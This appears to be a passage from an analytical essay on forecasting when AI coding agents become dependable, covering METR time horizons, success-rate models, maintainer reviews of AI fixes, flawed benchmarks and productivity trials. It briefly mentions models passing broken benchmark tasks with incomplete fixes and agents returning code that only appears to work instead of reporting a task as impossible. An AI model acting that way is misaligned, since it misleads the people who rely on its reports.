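It also affects how to judge Cotra's forecasts. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, very close to the November figure. But by March she considered that much too conservative and guessed that agents would reach more than 100 hours on tasks like METR's. So far, her first forecast looks better than her revision, though the revision might have looked better if METR still used the older tasks and could measure that far.

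The November update also covered tasks that software can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though they rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

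One likely reason is that models learn best from problems with checkable answers, and programmers often make decisions that nobody can check quickly. A programmer who chooses how to store a company's customer records may not find out for two years that the choice was bad.

### From half the time to 99% of the time

To estimate horizons at the higher success rates that most production work requires, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in human time. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

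p = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon, h, as the half-life. If h is 27 hours, the agent succeeds on 80% of 8.7-hour tasks and 99% of 24-minute tasks.

The model turned out to be too optimistic about short tasks. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for two models. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 44 minutes, but METR put it at 25. For o3, the prediction was 30 minutes and METR's figure was 20. (METR reads its 80% horizons off the fitted curve, so they are not entirely separate measurements.)

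Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026. A new analysis had convinced him that agents are most likely to fail early and become less likely to fail as they go on. It used a slightly more general formula:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

Setting k = 1 gives the original model. Estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, clustered around 0.6, and changed little as models improved. For people, k was about 0.37, so at the same 50% horizon, people would do better than AI on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

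The table applies the three formulas to a 27-hour horizon, using 0.6 for both β and k. The last column shows how long it would take to go from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length, if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and the curve keeps its shape.

| Formula | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | From 50% to 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 24 minutes | 22 months |
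| METR's curve | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes | 28 months |
| Declining failure rate | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 37 months |

The formulas roughly agree at an 80% success rate but differ by a factor of 17 at 99%. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Ord's preferred one, but not by enough to show which is right. In the fits Ord discusses, these two curves differ by a factor of 20 at 99%, and he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Still, under all three formulas, agents reach dependable performance about two to three years after they reach a 50% success rate.

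The averages also hide large differences between tasks of the same length. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This may be why the failure rate seems to decline as a task goes on. If an agent can't do some tasks at all, it fails those early, and the tasks it is still working on later are mostly ones it can do.

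Longer tasks show the same gap between occasional and regular success. Cotra reports that of 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. If people can tell in advance which kinds of task a model will do reliably, they could use it in production for some programming well before the trend in average performance suggests.

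Splitting a project into shorter tasks has limited benefit because every piece still has to succeed. Cotra expects splitting to work surprisingly well for many software projects, but notes that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

The best-known test of AI programming is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that users or developers reported in 12 open-source projects. An AI agent gets the report and the code as it was at the time, and writes a fix. A fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests, which the agent can't see.

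In an actual project, the maintainers also have to accept the fix. METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of the problems, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. Because such decisions vary this much, METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%.

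After that adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their adjusted test score. The maintainers objected to verbose or non-standard code, to fixes that broke something else, and sometimes to fixes that did not solve the reported problem. The results were similar when METR counted a fix as accepted if the maintainers considered it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

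The study probably overstates the problem in one way, because the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Other conditions favored the agents, because the maintainers ignored the usual requirement to write new tests and the human fixes averaged only about 17 changed lines.

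METR found only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but among models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The code quality of Anthropic's models had been improving, so current models probably do better, but no comparable study has measured by how much.

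Test scores have since become less informative. OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified had design faults and that models had been exposed to its problems during training, so it recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then checked the tasks and withdrew its recommendation, as its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. OpenAI's automated review judged 27% of the tasks broken, and experienced engineers put the figure at 34%.

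Some of the broken tasks rejected correct code because the tests required details that the instructions never mentioned. Others accepted incomplete code because the tests checked too little. If about 30% of tasks were broken, solving every sound task would give a score of only 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks too. It may have guessed the unstated requirements, seen the code before or passed with an incomplete fix. A forecaster who extrapolated the rise to 100% would be predicting success on all the broken tasks, where a pass doesn't show that the model solved the problem as instructed.

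### Real work inside OpenAI

AI companies have begun to report how well their agents do the work staff give them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results.

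OpenAI published more detailed figures on 18 November in a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and, without help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. An average over the three kinds of work would therefore be a poor guide to any of them.

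The figures also show that in ordinary work, the length of task agents can complete drops quickly as the required success rate rises. Naam calculated that the best models' 80% horizon, estimated from benchmarks, was 26.7 hours at the start of September. This was 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI, which was therefore about 12 minutes. OpenAI could truthfully report that its agents complete tasks lasting days, even if they are 80% reliable only on tasks lasting minutes.

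Naam discusses the objection that some real requests are impossible. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it can never reach 90%. A short 80% horizon may therefore partly reflect impossible requests. But a company deciding how closely to supervise an agent still needs to know whether the agent reports that a request is impossible or returns code that only appears to work.

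### Whether AI makes programmers faster

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects that they had known for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the programmers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

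The result surprised METR's researchers, partly because the best models could then fix 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The projects' high, partly unwritten standards may explain part of the result, as the later review study suggested. The programmers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and checking and correcting the rest took time. The trial covered people who knew their code extremely well, so it provides little evidence about beginners or people working on unfamiliar code.

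The most useful finding for forecasters is the gap of nearly 40 percentage points between what the programmers believed and what happened. It is another reason not to rely on staff surveys like the one at Anthropic.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought both estimates understated the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided.

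Suppose a programmer's tasks are equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the others. The average saving is 25%. If the programmer keeps all the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial will show no saving. METR can't correct for this without knowing which tasks people held back. METR also had trouble timing people who run several agents at once and do something else while they wait.

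The most rigorous way of measuring AI's benefit to programmers is becoming harder to use as they come to rely on AI, so METR is changing its methods. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions one alternative, which is to analyse transcripts of coding agents' work automatically. But a transcript doesn't show how long the programmer would have taken without AI, so researchers have to estimate it.

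### Amodei's forecast about 90% of code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that in three to six months (June to September 2025) AI would be "writing 90% of the code", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of the code. He added that programmers would still need to specify what the software should do and make the overall design decisions.

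AI Forecast Ledger counts the forecast as a miss. That is right if "the code" means all the code that programmers write. Alphabet said in late 2025 that AI generated about half of Google's code, and most companies were probably further behind. Daniotti and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2026 that AI had written about 29% of new Python functions by American contributors to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, at the end of 2024. The share was much lower in some other countries.

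Amodei said in October 2025 that the forecast was already true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Greenblatt examined that claim the same month and doubted that 90% was right for Anthropic as a whole on a straightforward reading. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson gave a range of 70–90% for the company. If the top of that range is right, the forecast came true at Anthropic about ten months after Amodei made it, roughly two to three times as long as he had predicted. For programming in general, the forecast was much further off.

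The graders disagree because Amodei did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. The share of code written by AI can change a lot depending on whether the count includes AI-suggested lines that a programmer accepts, lines that the programmer half rewrites, and scripts that run once and never enter the company's products.

Even a precise figure for the share of code written by AI would show little about how much people trust it. Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week by hand, then starts using agents that add 9,000. AI now writes 90% of the code, although the people write as much as before and may have to read ten times as much. If the 9,000 lines are experiments that nobody depends on, the team may be right not to check them closely. A bank that has mostly stopped writing code by hand but reviews every line could have the same 90% share.

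### Defects, security and review time

Companies' own records and experiments mostly show that AI increases output. Cui and colleagues combined three randomised experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, covering 4,867 programmers. Those with access to GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, completed about 26% more tasks. This doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's first trial, because less experienced programmers gained the most, and completing more tasks is not the same as finishing each one sooner.

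When programmers produce more code, there is more to review. In 2025, Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, analysed data from more than 10,000 programmers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but review time rose by 91% and bugs per programmer by 9%. Teams that adopt AI may differ in other ways, so AI may not have caused all of these changes.

Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared 807 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced code much faster at first, but the gain faded within a few months. Warnings from automatic quality checks rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 41%, and both increases lasted.

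Security improved more slowly than the ability to write working code. Veracode, a security company, tested more than 100 models on 80 short programming tasks, each with a secure and an insecure solution. In 2025, it reported that the models had chosen the insecure solution 45% of the time, and that newer and larger models were no better. The tasks did not ask for secure code, but customers usually don't specify security requirements either. Agents that run security checks on their own work should do better.

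These measurements all describe tools from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how many faults current agents introduce. They are more informative about how work shifts from writing code to reviewing and repairing it. Suppose a change takes a programmer two hours, and reviewing an agent's version takes 20 minutes. If half the agent's changes are good and the programmer redoes the rest, the average is 80 minutes, a saving of a third. But if one change in twelve has a fault that the reviewer misses and that later takes eight hours to repair, the average rises by 40 minutes, back to two hours.

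A better agent produces a larger share of good changes, but the remaining faults may be harder to spot, and reviewers who rarely find a fault may read less carefully. A company therefore can't tell from an agent's success rate alone whether it is worth using.

### Which measure to forecast

The best measure of production readiness would be the share of an agent's changes that go into use without human correction and cause no failures over the following months. It would need to specify the kind of work and the amount of review. A company can calculate this share from its own records, but no public source reports it over time. Of the published measures, the maintainers' decisions come closest because maintainers apply a real project's standards, but those decisions can't account for faults that appear only after release. OpenAI's internal success rates cover more realistic work, but come from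 one company's research.

The popular measures reach their milestones at different times because they require different things of the agent. The share of code written by AI comes early, since it can pass 90% while people still check everything. High test scores come next, since they require working code but usually allow isolated failures and don't measure style, maintenance or the handling of unclear instructions. Trust based on experience comes later, because people need to see many successes before they can rule out a rare but serious failure. People can also come to trust AI at any time based only on their impressions. The programmers in METR's first trial already believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

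A rough calculation shows how far apart these dates could be. It estimates when agents will succeed 99% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour, starting from METR's 27 hours in November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The last column also accounts for the 33-fold gap that Naam found between benchmarks and OpenAI's internal work for the same models, assuming the gap stays constant.

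| Formula | On METR's kind of task | On work like OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | Spring 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| METR's curve | Autumn 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| Declining failure rate | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |

All of these dates are very uncertain. Naam measured the gap at 80% success, so it could be larger at 99%, and he argues that it has been growing. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the dates in the last column would move to between 2030 and the end of 2032. But agents that test their own work or hand over tasks they can't do could become dependable much sooner than curves fitted to single attempts suggest.
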